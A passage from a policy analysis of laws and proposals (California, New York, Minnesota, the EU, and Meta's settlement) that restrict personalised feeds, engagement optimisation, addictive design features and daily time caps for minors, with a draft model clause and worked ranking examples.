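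The most detailed definition is in California's AB 1709. Rijo (2026), in *California fines platforms up to $50,000 per child served addictive feeds*, reports that covered platforms may not give anyone under 16 an "addictive feed", meaning one that selects or orders user-generated media based, "in whole or in part", on data about the viewer or the viewer's device. Because the definition depends on the data used rather than the feed's effect, it covers even a dull feed if it is personalised, but not a gripping feed that is the same for everyone.

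AB 1709 exempts posts the user has clearly asked for, search results that are not persistently tied to the user, the next item in an existing sequence from the same source, private messages, and privacy or accessibility settings. The law does not cover shopping and review sites or feeds that mainly serve cloud storage. Under-16s may keep an account if it has no addictive features.

The older California law, SB 976, requires a company to get a parent's verifiable consent before it gives anyone under 18 an addictive feed. Even with consent, a default setting limits that feed to one hour a day until the parent changes it (Rijo, 2026, *TikTok faces one-hour default teen feed limit in California after court loss*). In August 2026 a federal judge refused requests by Google, TikTok and Meta to block the consent rule (MediaPost, 2026, *California Can Enforce Social Media Recommendation Restrictions,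 Judge Says*). AB 1709 does not let parents make these choices. Stanciuc (2026), in *California has banned personalised feeds for under-16s*, contrasts AB 1709 with an Australian plan to make platforms prompt users to switch ranking off, and with Article 38 of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), which only requires platforms to offer an option without profiling and so helps only users who find it.

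New York's law applies to services that show user-generated content and get at least 20% of their user traffic interactions from personalised feeds over a rolling six months. Under the final rules, as summarised in Crowell & Moring's *New York Becomes First State to Restrict Addictive Social Media Features* (2026), minors by default see only posts from accounts they follow or have selected, in a set sequence such as chronological order. A minor who wants the personalised feed has to ask for it, and a parent has to agree. Either can withdraw consent later, and the service may not shut a minor out because consent was refused.

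Under these two laws, a father who wants his son to get more football videos has to agree to the personalised feed, and the consent rule doesn't stop the company from ranking that feed by watch time. A better rule would let the father agree only to recommendations based on topic.

The Minnesota Legislature's *HF 4138* (2026) would forbid "profile-based feeds" for children aged 15 or younger on platforms that have at least 10,000 account holders or have earned $1 billion in one of the past three years. Parents have to consent to the account, but they cannot lift the ban on the feed. The bill makes exceptions for accounts the child follows and for filtering out unsuitable posts by the child's age. It also excludes search terms and selections from its definition of personal information, but only those from "the current session".

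On a plain reading, this last limit, which is meant to stop covert tracking, also bars a platform from using most of what a user has openly told it. If a girl asks for volleyball videos on Monday, the platform may show them that day, but by Tuesday her request is part of her online history and can no longer be used. The same would apply to her clicks on "not interested". Drafters can avoid this by exempting stated preferences for as long as the user keeps them.

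### What a company can maximise without personal data

AB 1709 and the Minnesota bill restrict the use of information about the person looking at the feed, but not information about how everyone else behaved. A platform can therefore measure how long its users watch each video on average, put the longest-watched videos first and show the same list to every child. It could order posts from the accounts a child follows in the same way. AB 1709 also exempts signals about whether a user is a minor, so a company could apparently build a single feed for all its under-16s, ordered by what under-16s watch longest.

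People would probably spend less time on such a feed than on a personalised one, but perhaps not much less. In the Netflix estimate, showing everyone the same popular titles reduced engagement by only 12%, though the figure for a short-video app could be quite different. Either way, the feed would still have an engagement target.

New York's rules, as Crowell & Moring describe them, leave less room for this because posts must appear in a set sequence. The company can still influence which accounts a minor follows, for example by filling its sign-up suggestions with accounts whose followers stay longest. A definition that mentions only "media" may not cover a list of accounts.

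### The dispute over chronological feeds

A data ban usually results in a feed of posts from followed accounts, newest first. Critics object that this is a worse product and in some ways less safe. Calvert (2026), in *Banning Personalized Social Media Content Feeds for Minors Is Unproductive and Misguided*, calls AB 1709 deeply flawed and wants the courts to block it. In its complaint against SB 976, TikTok stresses that Americans uploaded more than 7 billion videos in 2025 and that nobody could sort through them unaided.

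A more specific complaint is that chronological order rewards the accounts that post most, because an account's share of the feed equals its share of the posts. If a 15-year-old follows 40 friends who each post once a day and 4 entertainment accounts that each post 30 times a day, the entertainment accounts supply 120 of the 160 daily posts (75%). Those accounts also have an incentive to post more.

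Another complaint is that ranking protects users, for example by pushing down spam and dubious sources. There is some evidence for this. In the 2020 experiment on Facebook and Instagram, Guess and colleagues found that the chronological feed showed people more content from untrustworthy sources on both platforms, but less uncivil content on Facebook.

A platform can easily solve the problem of frequent posters by showing at most 3 posts a day from any one account. In the example, this cap shrinks the feed to 52 posts, of which 12 (23%) come from the entertainment accounts. The cap applies equally to every account and needs no information about the viewer, so it is compatible with a data ban. New York requires a set sequence and mentions chronological order only as an example, so a published cap should be acceptable there too.

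Most protective filtering can also continue. A platform can remove spam, scams and posts that encourage self-harm before it orders the rest, because it can recognise them from the post and the sender. But it can no longer tailor protection to the viewer. A girl who follows ten accounts about dieting will get everything they post, and under the Minnesota wording the platform could not use her viewing history to show her fewer of these posts. But a chronological feed would not have used her pause on a video to lead her to those accounts.

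The objections therefore justify a cap on frequent posters and an exemption for safety, but not ranking by watch time. TikTok's point about volume is harder to answer, because teenagers who depend on search and friends' suggestions will miss things they would have liked. This matters most for those who have no like-minded people around them. The best remedy is to let teenagers say what they want to see, though a strict data ban can prevent this.

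### Bans on implicit signals

The EU has chosen to restrict implicit signals and keep stated preferences. Article 28 of the DSA requires online platforms accessible to minors, except micro and small enterprises, to ensure a high level of privacy, safety and security for minors. According to the Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Europe Unveils New Evidence-Based Guidelines to Advance Safer Platform Design for Minors*, the Commission's July 2025 guidelines on this duty state that recommender systems should not process implicit signals such as scrolling and clicks unless this is in the child's best interests. These systems should rely more on survey answers and chosen topics, and what a minor tells them should have a "lasting impact" on the feed, whereas the Minnesota bill sets a one-session limit.

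The "best interests" exception leaves a lot to the platform's judgment. A company that believes its recommendations are good for teenagers will conclude that using watch time improves them. The guidelines are not binding, although they influence how the Commission judges compliance with Article 28. The European Commission (2026) wrote in a reply to Parliament that it planned to evaluate the guidelines in 2026.

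Article 10 of the proposed KIDS Act would turn much of this into binding law. As Rijo (2026), in *EU KIDS Act sets 6-month deadline to disable existing under-15 accounts*, describes it, a recommender system would have to do four things for minors:

- give "priority and primary weight" to preferences the user has stated
- disable by default recommendations driven by implicit engagement signals from the minor's behaviour
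- use no personal data collected outside the service
- avoid suggesting content that puts the minor's privacy, safety or security at risk, including content that becomes risky through repetition.

The proposal covers social networks, video-sharing platforms, games, app stores, AI companions and general chatbots. Its design duties apply to every user unless the provider has established that the person is over 18 (Galissaire (2026), *Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU's Digital Rulebook?*). Non-profit encyclopaedias, educational and scientific services, open-source platforms and public authorities' services are exempt, and messaging services fall outside the definition of a social network (Dreyer, *Der geplante EU KIDS Act*). Parliament and the Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, must both agree before the proposal becomes law. On 1 December 2026 it was still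 a proposal, as was the Digital Fairness Act, a second bill with provisions on addictive design (Fernandes and Palumbo (2026), *From Buzzword to Legal Category*).

Three phrases in Article 10 need attention before then. "By default" implies that someone can switch the implicit signals back on, and it matters who can do so. Hardly any teenagers turned on Instagram's protections against excessive use, but Meta had no commercial reason to promote them. By contrast, a company that wants a setting switched on can ask users at every visit. The text should either forbid such prompts or keep the signals off permanently.

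The phrase "from the minor's behaviour" may be too narrow. If Article 10 restricts only signals drawn from minors, a company could learn from adults which videos hold people longest and rank those first for a 15-year-old. Rijo also reports that the definition of implicit signals is in recital 28. Recitals help courts interpret an EU law but are not binding on their own, so a definition this important belongs in an article.

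Giving stated preferences "primary weight" is hard to apply to the many teenagers who will never choose a topic or answer a survey. Without those preferences, whatever signal comes second determines the order of their feeds.

Minnesota has the most careful definition of a stated preference. The definition already supports a duty in state law to publish how ranking works, and HF 4138 leaves it unchanged. "Expressed preferences" must be "freely given, considered, specific, and unambiguous". They cannot be based on time spent, or on comments, reshares and similar actions that people may take on posts they consider low in quality. A platform also cannot obtain them through a manipulative interface. The exclusion of comments is consistent with Epstein and colleagues' finding that people on X often replied to posts that did not match their values.

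The definition does not mention likes. A like is quick, but it is also deliberate and favourable, and a company would argue that it shows a preference as clearly as choosing a topic does. If likes count as explicit, they will probably become the main signal in any feed that is barred from using watch time, because users give far more likes than survey answers.

### How watch time returns through likes

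Suppose a feed has six videos to rank for a 14-year-old and the company has predicted her reaction to each. The numbers are invented.

| Video | Watch time (seconds) | Chance of a like (%) | Chance of a reply (%) | Rank by watch time | Rank by likes | Rank by likes + replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prank compilation | 55 | 9 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Dance challenge | 50 | 8 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
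| Quarrel between influencers | 45 | 2 | 6 | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| How volcanoes erupt | 30 | 5 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| A friend's holiday clip | 20 | 6 | 1 | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| Swimming club notice | 10 | 1 | 0 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

A regulator now forbids the use of watch time, and the company ranks by likes alone. The quarrel drops from third place to fifth, and the friend's clip moves up to third. But the prank and the dance, two of the three longest-watched videos, stay in the top two places. If the girl watches the first three videos, she spends 125 seconds on them, compared with 150 before the ban. Three videos picked at random would take 105 seconds on average, so the ban removes only 25 of the 45 extra seconds that ranking by watch time produced.

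This happens even if nobody at the company intends it, because likes and watch time are correlated. People tend to like what they enjoy and watch it for longer, and someone who leaves after two seconds rarely presses the like button.

If somebody does intend it, the company can recover the rest. Suppose its engineers try several formulas in A/B tests and keep the one with the longest sessions. They find that adding the chance of a reply to the chance of a like works well, because quarrels draw replies. The prank, the dance and the quarrel return to the first three places, in the same order as before the ban, and the girl again spends 150 seconds on them. An inspector who read the code would find only likes and replies, not watch time, because the company now applies that target in the test before release instead of in the model.

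Banning replies as well would help only until the engineers found another substitute. That substitute could be a property of the video, such as its length or whether the outcome comes in the last second. With enough permitted inputs, engineers can predict watch time fairly well without feeding watch time itself to the ranking model. A list of forbidden inputs therefore makes the target harder to reach, but cannot remove it while the company still chooses between versions by how long people stay.

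### Bans on the aim

The European Parliament's resolution *Protection of minors online* (2025) comes closest to a ban on the aim itself. It calls on the Commission to propose legislation that would, among other things, "ban engagement-based recommender algorithms for minors". The proposed ban would cover "all platforms and other traders", with no stated exception for parental consent. In a separate paragraph, Parliament also asks that social media and video-sharing platforms stop using profiling to present content to minors. The KIDS Act contains neither the ban on the aim nor the ban on this use of data in that form, although Article 10 would require companies to design recommendations so that they do not exploit a minor's attention.

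"Engagement-based" could describe an algorithm that learns from engagement or one that tries to increase it. In the same paragraph, Parliament expresses concern about systems that promote extreme or highly personalised content "to maximise user engagement", which suggests that it meant the second. The difference matters to companies because a ban on the aim alone would still let them use watch time to predict which videos a teenager will later call worthwhile. They would keep their data and personalisation but have to use them for a different aim. This is the main attraction of an aim ban, given the evidence that people benefit from good matching.

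It is difficult to prove what a feed aims at, because any company can rename its target. Zuckerberg told jurors that a "milestone" for daily minutes was not a goal, and the engineers who tested a questionnaire in a video app classed active days per week as "user satisfaction". The evidence about Meta's aims came out through lawsuits, often a decade after the events, which is too slow for a regulator.

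Effects are easier to observe than purposes, but a rule based on effects alone would cover too much. A feed that gets better at finding what teenagers like will often keep them longer, as better recommendations did at Netflix. The KIDS Act's article on design features covers features "intended or likely" to encourage compulsive or excessive use. Under that wording, a regulator would not have to prove intent, but somebody would have to decide how much use is excessive.

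References to purpose can also make a data ban harder to enforce, so they are safer in a preamble. AB 1709 describes addictive features as "psychologically exploitative", meant to maximise engagement and foreseeably leading to compulsive use, and then names personalised feeds and autoplay. If a court treated that description as a separate condition, California would have to prove the intention and the foreseeable harm for each feed, and the data ban would no longer be simple to apply.

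### A model clause

The following draft combines an aim ban with limits on signals, because each covers a gap in the other.

1. A provider must not optimise a minor's feed for engagement.
2. "Feed" means any set of posts, videos or accounts that the provider selects or orders for a user, including the next item to play.
3. "Engagement" means how much or how often people use the service, including viewing time, the number of items viewed, the length of visits and the number of return visits.
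4. A provider optimises a feed for engagement if it (a) counts higher engagement among minors in favour of a ranking method when it chooses between methods, or (b) gives significant weight to implicit signals from any user.
5. "Implicit signal" means behaviour from which the provider infers a preference that the user has not stated on purpose. Likes, comments and shares are implicit signals. Follows, chosen topics, survey answers and requests to see more or less of something are not.
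6. Implicit signals have significant weight if leaving all of them out would change more than one in ten of the first 50 items that a minor sees on an average day.
7. Paragraph 4(b) does not apply to the use of implicit signals to (a) reduce a minor's exposure to harms on a list published by the regulator, (b) answer a search during the same visit, or (c) detect spam, fraud or attacks on the service. The provider must not use them for any other ranking purpose.

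**"Engagement".** Minnesota law defines engagement as a user's "utilization" of the platform. That definition works for a duty to publish statistics but would be too broad for a ban, because a company that fixed a crash would be increasing utilization. The draft covers only the amount and frequency of use. It lists several measures because a company barred from raising one can raise another. Renaming a measure "satisfaction" does not exempt it, because the definition depends on what the company counts.

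**"Optimise".** Compliance with paragraph 4(a) depends on which results counted in favour of a change, not on what managers really wanted. When VK's product team tested its new ranking, it looked for a rise of at least 5% in videos per session. Using that criterion for a feed used by minors would break the rule. If the company had released the same change because dislikes fell, it would have complied, even if sessions also became longer. The company may still monitor its usage figures for faults, since a sudden drop often means something has broken.

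The draft's weakest point is that a team could choose a version based on its usage figures and write down another reason. This matters less where software agents choose between versions, as in *AgentX*, because the agents need explicit criteria, which leave a record.

**"Significant weight".** The size of a weight in a formula is a poor guide to its effect. Suppose the same six videos are ranked by the chance of a like, in percentage points, plus a weight for each second of predicted watch time. A weight of 0.05 gives the same order as likes alone, while a weight of 0.25 gives the same order as watch time alone, even though likes have a weight of 1. Under paragraph 6, the signals' weight is therefore measured by how much the feed changes when they are left out.

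The test has to leave out all the signals together. If a company uses likes, replies and a little watch time, removing watch time alone may change nothing because the other two carry the same information. The figures of one in ten and 50 items are starting points that a regulator would have to adjust after seeing real feeds. AB 1709 avoids thresholds by using the phrase "in whole or in part". This is simpler to enforce, but it also covers harmless uses of data, such as showing German posts to a German speaker, unless an exception exempts them.

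Paragraph 5 treats likes as implicit, which many people will find strange, because of the 20 seconds that survived in the example. This disadvantages teenagers who use likes to tell the feed what they want, though a "show me more of this" button would replace most of that function. A legislator who finds this too strict could allow likes and rely on paragraph 4(a) to stop companies from tuning them for time.

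The words **"from any user"** close the two gaps described earlier: the most-watched list, which uses everybody's behaviour, and the feed for minors that learns from adults. The drawback is that new users who have stated no preferences would get posts from accounts they follow, recent posts and whatever the staff had picked by hand, which some would find dull.

For safety, a platform needs to be able to notice that a teenager has seen thirty videos about dieting this week and to show fewer. It can often do so from a record of what it displayed, without recording how the teenager reacted. That would also be the simplest way to meet the KIDS Act's duty on repeated exposure while its implicit signals are off. Where the platform needs reactions, paragraph 7 allows them, but only for harms on a published list. Without the list, the exemption would undo the rule, because moving one video down moves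 another up. A company could label the volcano film, the friend's clip and the club notice "low quality" and demote them for the user's protection, which would leave the three longest-watched videos on top.

**Search.** A girl who searches for "headache" should get results about headaches, and the platform may use what she clicks to refine them during that visit. The exemption ends there, so that one worried search does not fill her feed for months. If she wants more on the subject, she can follow an account or choose the topic. Paragraph 4(a) still applies to the order of the results, which a company could otherwise arrange to keep her searching.

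Spam filters mostly examine the sender: how fast an account posts, how many strangers it contacts and how many people report it. Some also use viewers' behaviour, such as thousands of users closing a video within a second. But people also close videos quickly because they are bored, so a filter that removed every video people left early would in effect rank by watch time. The exemption for these filters should therefore name spam, fraud and attacks, and avoid broad words such as "integrity" or "quality".

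## Limiting design features and hours of use instead

To enforce a ban on engagement targets, an inspector has to find out which test results a company counted in favour of a product change. A legislature can instead ban features that lengthen visits or prompt new ones, or cap the hours a minor may spend on a product, and both kinds of rule are easier to check.

Under either rule, the company may still want more of a teenager's time and seek it in ways the rule does not cover. Researchers have studied caps on hours more than bans on design features, and the results are mostly discouraging for limits that teenagers can get around.

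### How features lengthen or multiply visits

| Feature | What it raises | How it works | Likely substitute after a ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infinite scroll | Session length | Removes the end of the page, where a reader would decide whether to go on | A "show more" button after every 200 posts |
| Autoplay | Session length | Starts the next video unless the user stops it | A swipe that starts the next video |
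| Notifications | Return frequency | Prompt visits the user had not planned | Number badges on the app's icon, emails |
| Streaks | Return frequency | Make the user lose something by missing a day | Weekly challenges, rewards that expire |
| Posting rewards | Return frequency | Bring the author back to see reactions and give friends something new to look at | More reach for accounts that post often |

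In the two-selves model, infinite scroll and autoplay give the reflective self fewer chances to leave. Brennan Schaffner and colleagues tested this for autoplay in a small experiment with Netflix users, published in 2025. People who switched autoplay off watched less per day and in shorter sessions. The participants were adults, and a Netflix episode can last most of an hour, so the effect could be larger or smaller for a 14-year-old watching a feed of short videos.

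The evidence on notifications is mixed. In a 2019 experiment by Nicholas Fitz and colleagues, phone users in India who received their notifications in three batches a day were in a better mood and felt more in control of their phones. Those who received none felt more anxious about missing something. Cynthia Dekker and colleagues reported in 2024 that a week without notifications did not reduce the time people spent on their phones or how often they checked them. A teenager with an established habit may open the app anyway, so a rule that silences notifications could improve concentration and sleep without much effect on how often teenagers return to the app. Fitz's result also supports bundling daytime notifications rather than banning them.

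Streaks are easier to judge because researchers can change the display without changing anything else. Jackie Silverman and Alixandra Barasch (2023) found that people were more likely to continue an activity when a log showed an unbroken streak than when it showed a broken one, even if they had done the same amount before. Streaks can therefore help a company keep users or cause it to lose them, since a teenager who loses a 200-day streak may stop altogether. Many apps let users repair or freeze a streak for this reason, sometimes for money.

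Rewards for posting affect more people than the child who receives them. A post gives friends a reason to visit, the app can notify them about it, and their reactions bring the child back. Björn Lindström and colleagues (2021) analysed more than a million posts and found that people posted again sooner when they had been getting more likes. A company can strengthen this effect by adding points or badges to the likes.

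### Rules on features in the EU and the United States

Article 9 of the EU KIDS Act, which the Commission proposed on 17 September 2026, is the most detailed of the proposed rules. According to Galissaire, it would bar social media and video-sharing platforms from designing or operating their services in ways "intended or likely" to encourage compulsive or excessive use by minors. It lists autoplay, endless feeds without meaningful breaks, notifications meant to pull minors back, rewards for posting or livestreaming, and mechanisms that press users to return regularly or lose benefits. Streaks fall under the last of these.

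Fernandes and Palumbo point out that the KIDS Act and the Digital Fairness Act, which the Commission proposed on 11 November 2026, are the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their operative provisions. The Digital Fairness Act is a consumer law, so it covers more than platforms. According to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), it would add nearly twenty specific obligations, and breaching any of them would automatically count as an unfair practice. One would require traders to disable paid-for virtual currencies for minors until a parent approves them, if the product is aimed at minors or the trader knows minors use it. The Commission could fine companies up to 6% of worldwide turnover in cases that affect much of the EU. As of 12 November, Parliament and the Council had not yet taken positions on the proposal.

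The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess and reduce systemic risks, and the Commission has already applied this duty to design features. In February 2026 it reached the preliminary view that TikTok had broken the law. Verfassungsblog (2026) reports that the finding concerned infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and personalised recommendations. The Commission also considered TikTok's screen-time tools too easy to dismiss. However, DSA Observatory (2026) argues that the Act does not address addictive design as such and gives consumers no concrete rights against platforms.

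In the United States, the main proposal is the Kids Online Safety Act, which senators reintroduced in May 2025. It defines a "design feature" as any part of a platform that "will encourage or increase the frequency, time spent, or activity of minors". The bill's examples include infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications, rewards for use, in-game purchases and filters that alter a person's appearance. It defines a minor as someone under 17. Federal proposals like it had not become law when *A view from DC*, a column from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, discussed them after the Meta settlement.

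On its own, the American definition would cover a better search box or a fix for a crash, because both could increase use. It is workable because the bill regulates design features rather than banning them. Platforms would have to take reasonable care to prevent certain harms, including eating disorders and compulsive use, when they create and use such features, and they would have to give minors a way to limit them. An outright ban that used the same definition would forbid most improvements to a product.

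### A list or a general standard

With a list of prohibited features, companies know in advance what they may not do, but they can also see what is still allowed. A ban on autoplay might not cover a short-video app where the next clip begins when the user swipes, because the company could argue that the swipe is a request. Drafters can reduce this problem by defining features by their function. For example, "playing an item that the user has not individually chosen" covers the swipe as well.

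The phrase "endless content feeds without meaningful breaks" has a similar weakness, because a company could show a card after every 200 videos and call it a meaningful break. The text could instead require the feed to stop after 20 minutes, show no preview of the next item and resume only when the user chooses to go on. Instagram's staff had fears about the much gentler "Take a Break" reminder, which suggests that even an optional stop would have some effect.

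In *Children protection online in the EU* (2025), the consumer organisation BEUC asked for an "open list" of banned practices, which names examples but also covers similar practices. The Digital Fairness Act uses a related method for deceptive design, combining a general prohibition with a blacklist that the Commission could extend without new legislation. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, a dispute is likely over how far the Commission may go, because under the EU treaties only the legislature can decide the essential elements of a law.

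A general standard can cover features that legislators did not anticipate. In April 2024 TikTok launched TikTok Lite in France and Spain, an app that gave users points for watching videos, liking them and inviting friends. The Digital Services Act had no rule on such rewards, but the European Commission opened proceedings under the Act's general duty to manage risks, and TikTok suspended the programme within days. In August 2024 TikTok made a binding commitment to withdraw the programme from the EU permanently.

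The Commission took much longer over infinite scroll. It opened its main investigation into TikTok's design in February 2024 and needed two years to reach a preliminary view. TikTok could give up a new rewards programme with little loss, but the endless feed is central to its product and worth defending through years of legal argument. A general standard therefore takes longest to enforce against the features that drive the most use, and a legislature should name those features explicitly.

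Critics can fairly complain that "excessive" is vague. Counting hours would not fix this, since Xiao and colleagues found that signs of addictive use, but not total screen time, predicted harm. A regulator could instead ask a sample of minors about those signs and whether they had used a product longer than they meant to.

Whether a feature is "likely" to encourage excessive use is easier to judge than it seems, since large companies often know from their A/B tests how much each feature lengthens a visit. A rule could presume that a feature encourages excessive use if the company's own test showed that it raised minors' session length or return frequency by more than a set percentage. The company could rebut the presumption with evidence that the minors were glad of the extra time. Combining this presumption with a short list of named features would provide certainty about autoplay and streaks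 and some protection against whatever features replace them.

### Limits on hours

| Measure | Who it covers | Limit | Who can lift it | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok's screen-time prompt | Under 18 | 60 minutes a day | The teenager, with a passcode | Voluntary, introduced in 2023 |
| Virginia, SB 854 | Under 16 | 1 hour a day per app | A parent | Passed in 2025; blocked by a court |
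| EU KIDS Act, "mini accounts" | 13 and 14 | 1 hour a day | A parent supervises the account | Proposed on 17 September 2026 |
| Meta's settlement | Under 18 in participating states | 2 hours a day across Instagram and Facebook; no access from midnight to 6 a.m. | A parent, for the daily limit | Court judgment of 26 August 2026 |
| China's rules on online games | Under 18 | 8 to 9 p.m. on Fridays, weekends and public holidays | Nobody | In force since September 2021 |
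| South Korea's shutdown law | Under 16 | No online games from midnight to 6 a.m. | Nobody | In force from 2011 to the end of 2021 |

China's rule is the strictest, at about three hours in a normal week, and it replaced a 2019 limit of 90 minutes a day. Games companies enforce it by requiring players to register with their real names and identity numbers. Virginia's rule is much weaker because it counts each app separately. A 15-year-old with accounts on five platforms could spend five hours a day on them without a parent's permission. *EU proposes Kids Act banning social media for under-13s* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the KIDS Act combines its one-hour limit for 13- and 14-year-olds with other restrictions on features and contacts.

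Meta's settlement is the most important test of a cap so far, because it applies to two of the largest services and is backed by a court order. The parties had negotiated for more than two years, with technical experts on both sides, according to the Oregon Department of Justice's *Joint Motion for Entry* (2026). Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers signed the consent judgment on 26 August 2026, the day the attorneys general announced the deal, according to PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* (2026). The product changes are due within six months of that date, by about the end of February 2027.

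Fortune's *Meta's $17 billion teen safety settlement is really a 1% tax* (2026) sets out the main limits. The two-hour limit covers both apps and all of a teenager's accounts combined, so opening a second account does not add time. Only a parent can lift that limit. Meta must also block access from midnight to 6 a.m. Meta (2026) adds that it will mute notifications during school hours. The limits exempt direct messages, which addresses the worry that a lockout could cut a teenager off from friends during a crisis at night. None of these measures apply to a teenager whom Meta mistakes for an adult, so the settlement also sets targets for recognising minors.

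The settlement restricts features less than some reports implied. Fortune described curbs on infinite scroll and autoplay as the core of the deal. Techopedia quotes a critic named Rubinowitz, who says that the deal leaves infinite scroll untouched and that autoplay stays on unless a parent turns it off. Rubinowitz is right about infinite scroll, since section II of the agreement has no term on it. The agreement does require Meta to hide like counts by default. *Unpacking Meta's Massive Settlement with State Attorneys General* (Calvert, 2026) observes that settlements are compromises, so a feature's absence from this one is little evidence of whether the states thought it harmful.

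According to PPC Land, Meta has guaranteed payments of $12.19 billion and could pay up to $17.21 billion over ten years. Early reports rounded the maximum up to $18 billion. Part of the money depends on whether rivals adopt similar measures, so the parties have a financial interest in what those companies do. Bansal and Hendrix (2026) also stress in *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* how much of the deal depends on Meta's competitors.

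The terms avoid the free-speech objections that a statute faces because Meta agreed to them. A court blocked Virginia's law, and IAPP notes that courts have generally stopped the few states that tried to impose hard limits, so a legislature can't assume it could enact the terms Meta accepted.

### Whether time limits reduce use

TikTok's daily time limit for teenagers shows how little a limit does when the user can dismiss it. In March 2023 the company announced that it would set a 60-minute daily limit for every account belonging to a user under 18. Teenagers who reached the limit could enter a passcode and keep using the app. In a test of the limit, described in internal documents that became public in October 2024 through a lawsuit by Kentucky, average use among teenagers fell from about 108.5 minutes a day to 107.

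That is a drop of 1.4%, and teenagers who supposedly had a one-hour limit still averaged nearly two hours. According to the same documents, TikTok judged the tool partly by whether it improved public trust through media coverage, and a project manager wrote that the goal was not to reduce time spent. Limits can reduce use, as they did in the experiment by Allcott and his co-authors, but the adults in that experiment had chosen their own limits, and many could not undo them on the spot.

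China's limits are much stricter on paper. David Zendle and colleagues (2023) examined the 2019 rules using records of more than 7 billion hours of play from over 2 billion accounts in China. They found no credible evidence that heavy play had become less common. An account was 1.14 times as likely to show heavy play in a given week after the rules took effect, but the researchers had decided in advance to treat only a twofold change as meaningful. A further analysis covering the stricter 2021 rules gave similar results.

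The study cannot show that minors ignored the limits, because its records did not include players' ages and covered only games that sent data to one software supplier. If minors were a tenth of heavy players and all of them stopped, heavy play overall would fall by only a tenth, far short of a twofold change. The study does rule out a large fall in heavy gaming across the population.

By contrast, the games company Tencent reported that minors accounted for 0.7% of the time spent on its games in China in September 2021, down from 6.4% a year earlier. This counts only accounts registered to minors, so a child who plays under a grandparent's identity number is counted as an adult. Play by minors probably fell by less than Tencent's figures suggest, but by more than Zendle's could detect.

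South Korea's law had the narrower purpose of getting children to bed. Choi and colleagues (2018) used national surveys from 2011 to 2015 to compare adolescents young enough to fall under the law with older ones. Internet use fell slightly at first, but the difference did not last, and they found no effect of practical importance on internet addiction or sleep. Changho Lee and colleagues (2017) had estimated a similarly modest effect. The law covered online games on computers but not, in practice, games on phones, and children could log in with a parent's registration number. Children who had never played after midnight also did not have to change their habits.

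The government abolished the law at the end of 2021. Its midnight-to-6 a.m. window matches the one in Meta's settlement. Meta's block applies to phones, where teenagers now spend their evenings, so it should work better than the law did. But a 14-year-old who has to get up at 6:30 a.m. is already losing sleep at 11 p.m., and a block that starts at midnight only protects those who stay up longest. If the purpose is to protect sleep, the hours should depend on age and on whether there is school the next day.

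A cap on hours of use can help some people if they keep to it. Helen Thai and colleagues (2023) ran a three-week experiment with 220 Canadian students aged 17 to 25, all with symptoms of anxiety or depression. Those assigned to limit social media to an hour a day averaged 78 minutes, compared with 188 in the other group, and came to feel better about their appearance and weight. All the students were volunteers and knew which group they were in, which may have influenced their answers.

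Meta's changes are too recent to have produced results. Better evidence on minors should come from Bradford in England, where Amy Orben, Dan Lewer and colleagues announced a trial in January 2026. They planned to recruit about 4,000 pupils aged 12 to 15, limit half of them to an hour of social media a day and block that half's access from 9 p.m. to 7 a.m. Whole year groups would share the same conditions, which addresses Cunningham's objection to experiments on isolated individuals. The researchers expected their first results in 2027.

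### Displacement to other apps

A cap on one service may send teenagers to another. A girl who has used up her two hours on Instagram at 8 p.m. can immediately open TikTok and find many of the same clips. Meta says its measures "will only be truly effective" if TikTok and YouTube adopt them too. That prediction is reasonable, but it also suits Meta, which does not want to lose users to its rivals, and Fortune reads the deal as an attempt to constrain those rivals.

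When use of one app is limited, how much time people shift to others seems to depend on what else is available. Avinash Collis and Felix Eggers (2022) limited half of a group of university students to ten minutes a day on the social media apps in their study. These students moved to instant messaging. Their total time on digital devices did not fall, and their wellbeing and grades did not change. In an earlier experiment by Guy Aridor, an economist who also worked on the Netflix holdout study, people who lost access to Instagram or YouTube on their phones spent some of that time on other apps and some off their phones.

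An experiment on Facebook had more encouraging results. Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2020) paid American adults to deactivate their accounts for four weeks, which freed about an hour a day. Participants also spent less time on other social media, and more time watching television and seeing friends and family. They may previously have been picking up their phones to check Facebook and then opening other apps.

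None of these studies shows what happens when a whole school class reaches its limit. Friends who move to another app together can continue their conversations there, which would make displacement larger than in an experiment on individuals. Instagram may also become less attractive before students reach the limit, because fewer classmates are there to reply.

Displacement is not always harmful. If a teenager spends an hour messaging friends instead of scrolling a ranked feed, her total screen time is unchanged, but she is talking to people she knows. If she spends that hour on a rival service's feed, the limit has achieved nothing. A legislature can prevent teenagers from switching to a rival's feed by applying one combined limit to all services of the same type. Companies would then have to share data on how long each teenager had used their services, unless the phone's operating system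 tracked the time. In August 2023, China's internet regulator proposed device-level limits ranging from 40 minutes a day for children under 8 to two hours for those aged 16 and 17.

### What a cap leaves unchanged

Béjar, the former Meta engineering director, objects that a time limit does not change what the product delivers during the permitted hours. Rubinowitz makes the same point about the settlement: "The states put a meter on the machine." The campaign group EPIC likewise wants action on the underlying data practices (*Meta Reaches $18 Billion Settlement with States over Youth Social Media Harms*, 2026).

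The objection is strongest for teenagers who never reach the limit. Meta projected that the average Instagram user would spend 46 minutes a day on the app in 2026, less than half of the two-hour limit, although teenagers may spend more. The limit changes nothing for a girl who spends 50 minutes a day on videos about dieting. Even if it cuts a boy's use from three hours a day to two, the software can fill those two hours with the same material, chosen in the same way.

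Supporters of a cap can reply that it is easy to verify, because a regulator can check whether the app stops after 120 minutes without having to work out what a manager intended. A cap also works when the regulator has misunderstood the software. If engineers get round a ban on watch-time targets by optimizing for likes and replies instead, the videos still stop at the limit.

A cap also reduces what a company gains from making its feed harder to leave. Suppose three teenagers would spend 40, 100 and 180 minutes a day on an app, and its engineers find a change that raises everyone's use by 10%.

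| | Before the change (minutes) | After the change (minutes) | Gain (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cap | 40 + 100 + 180 = 320 | 44 + 110 + 198 = 352 | 32 |
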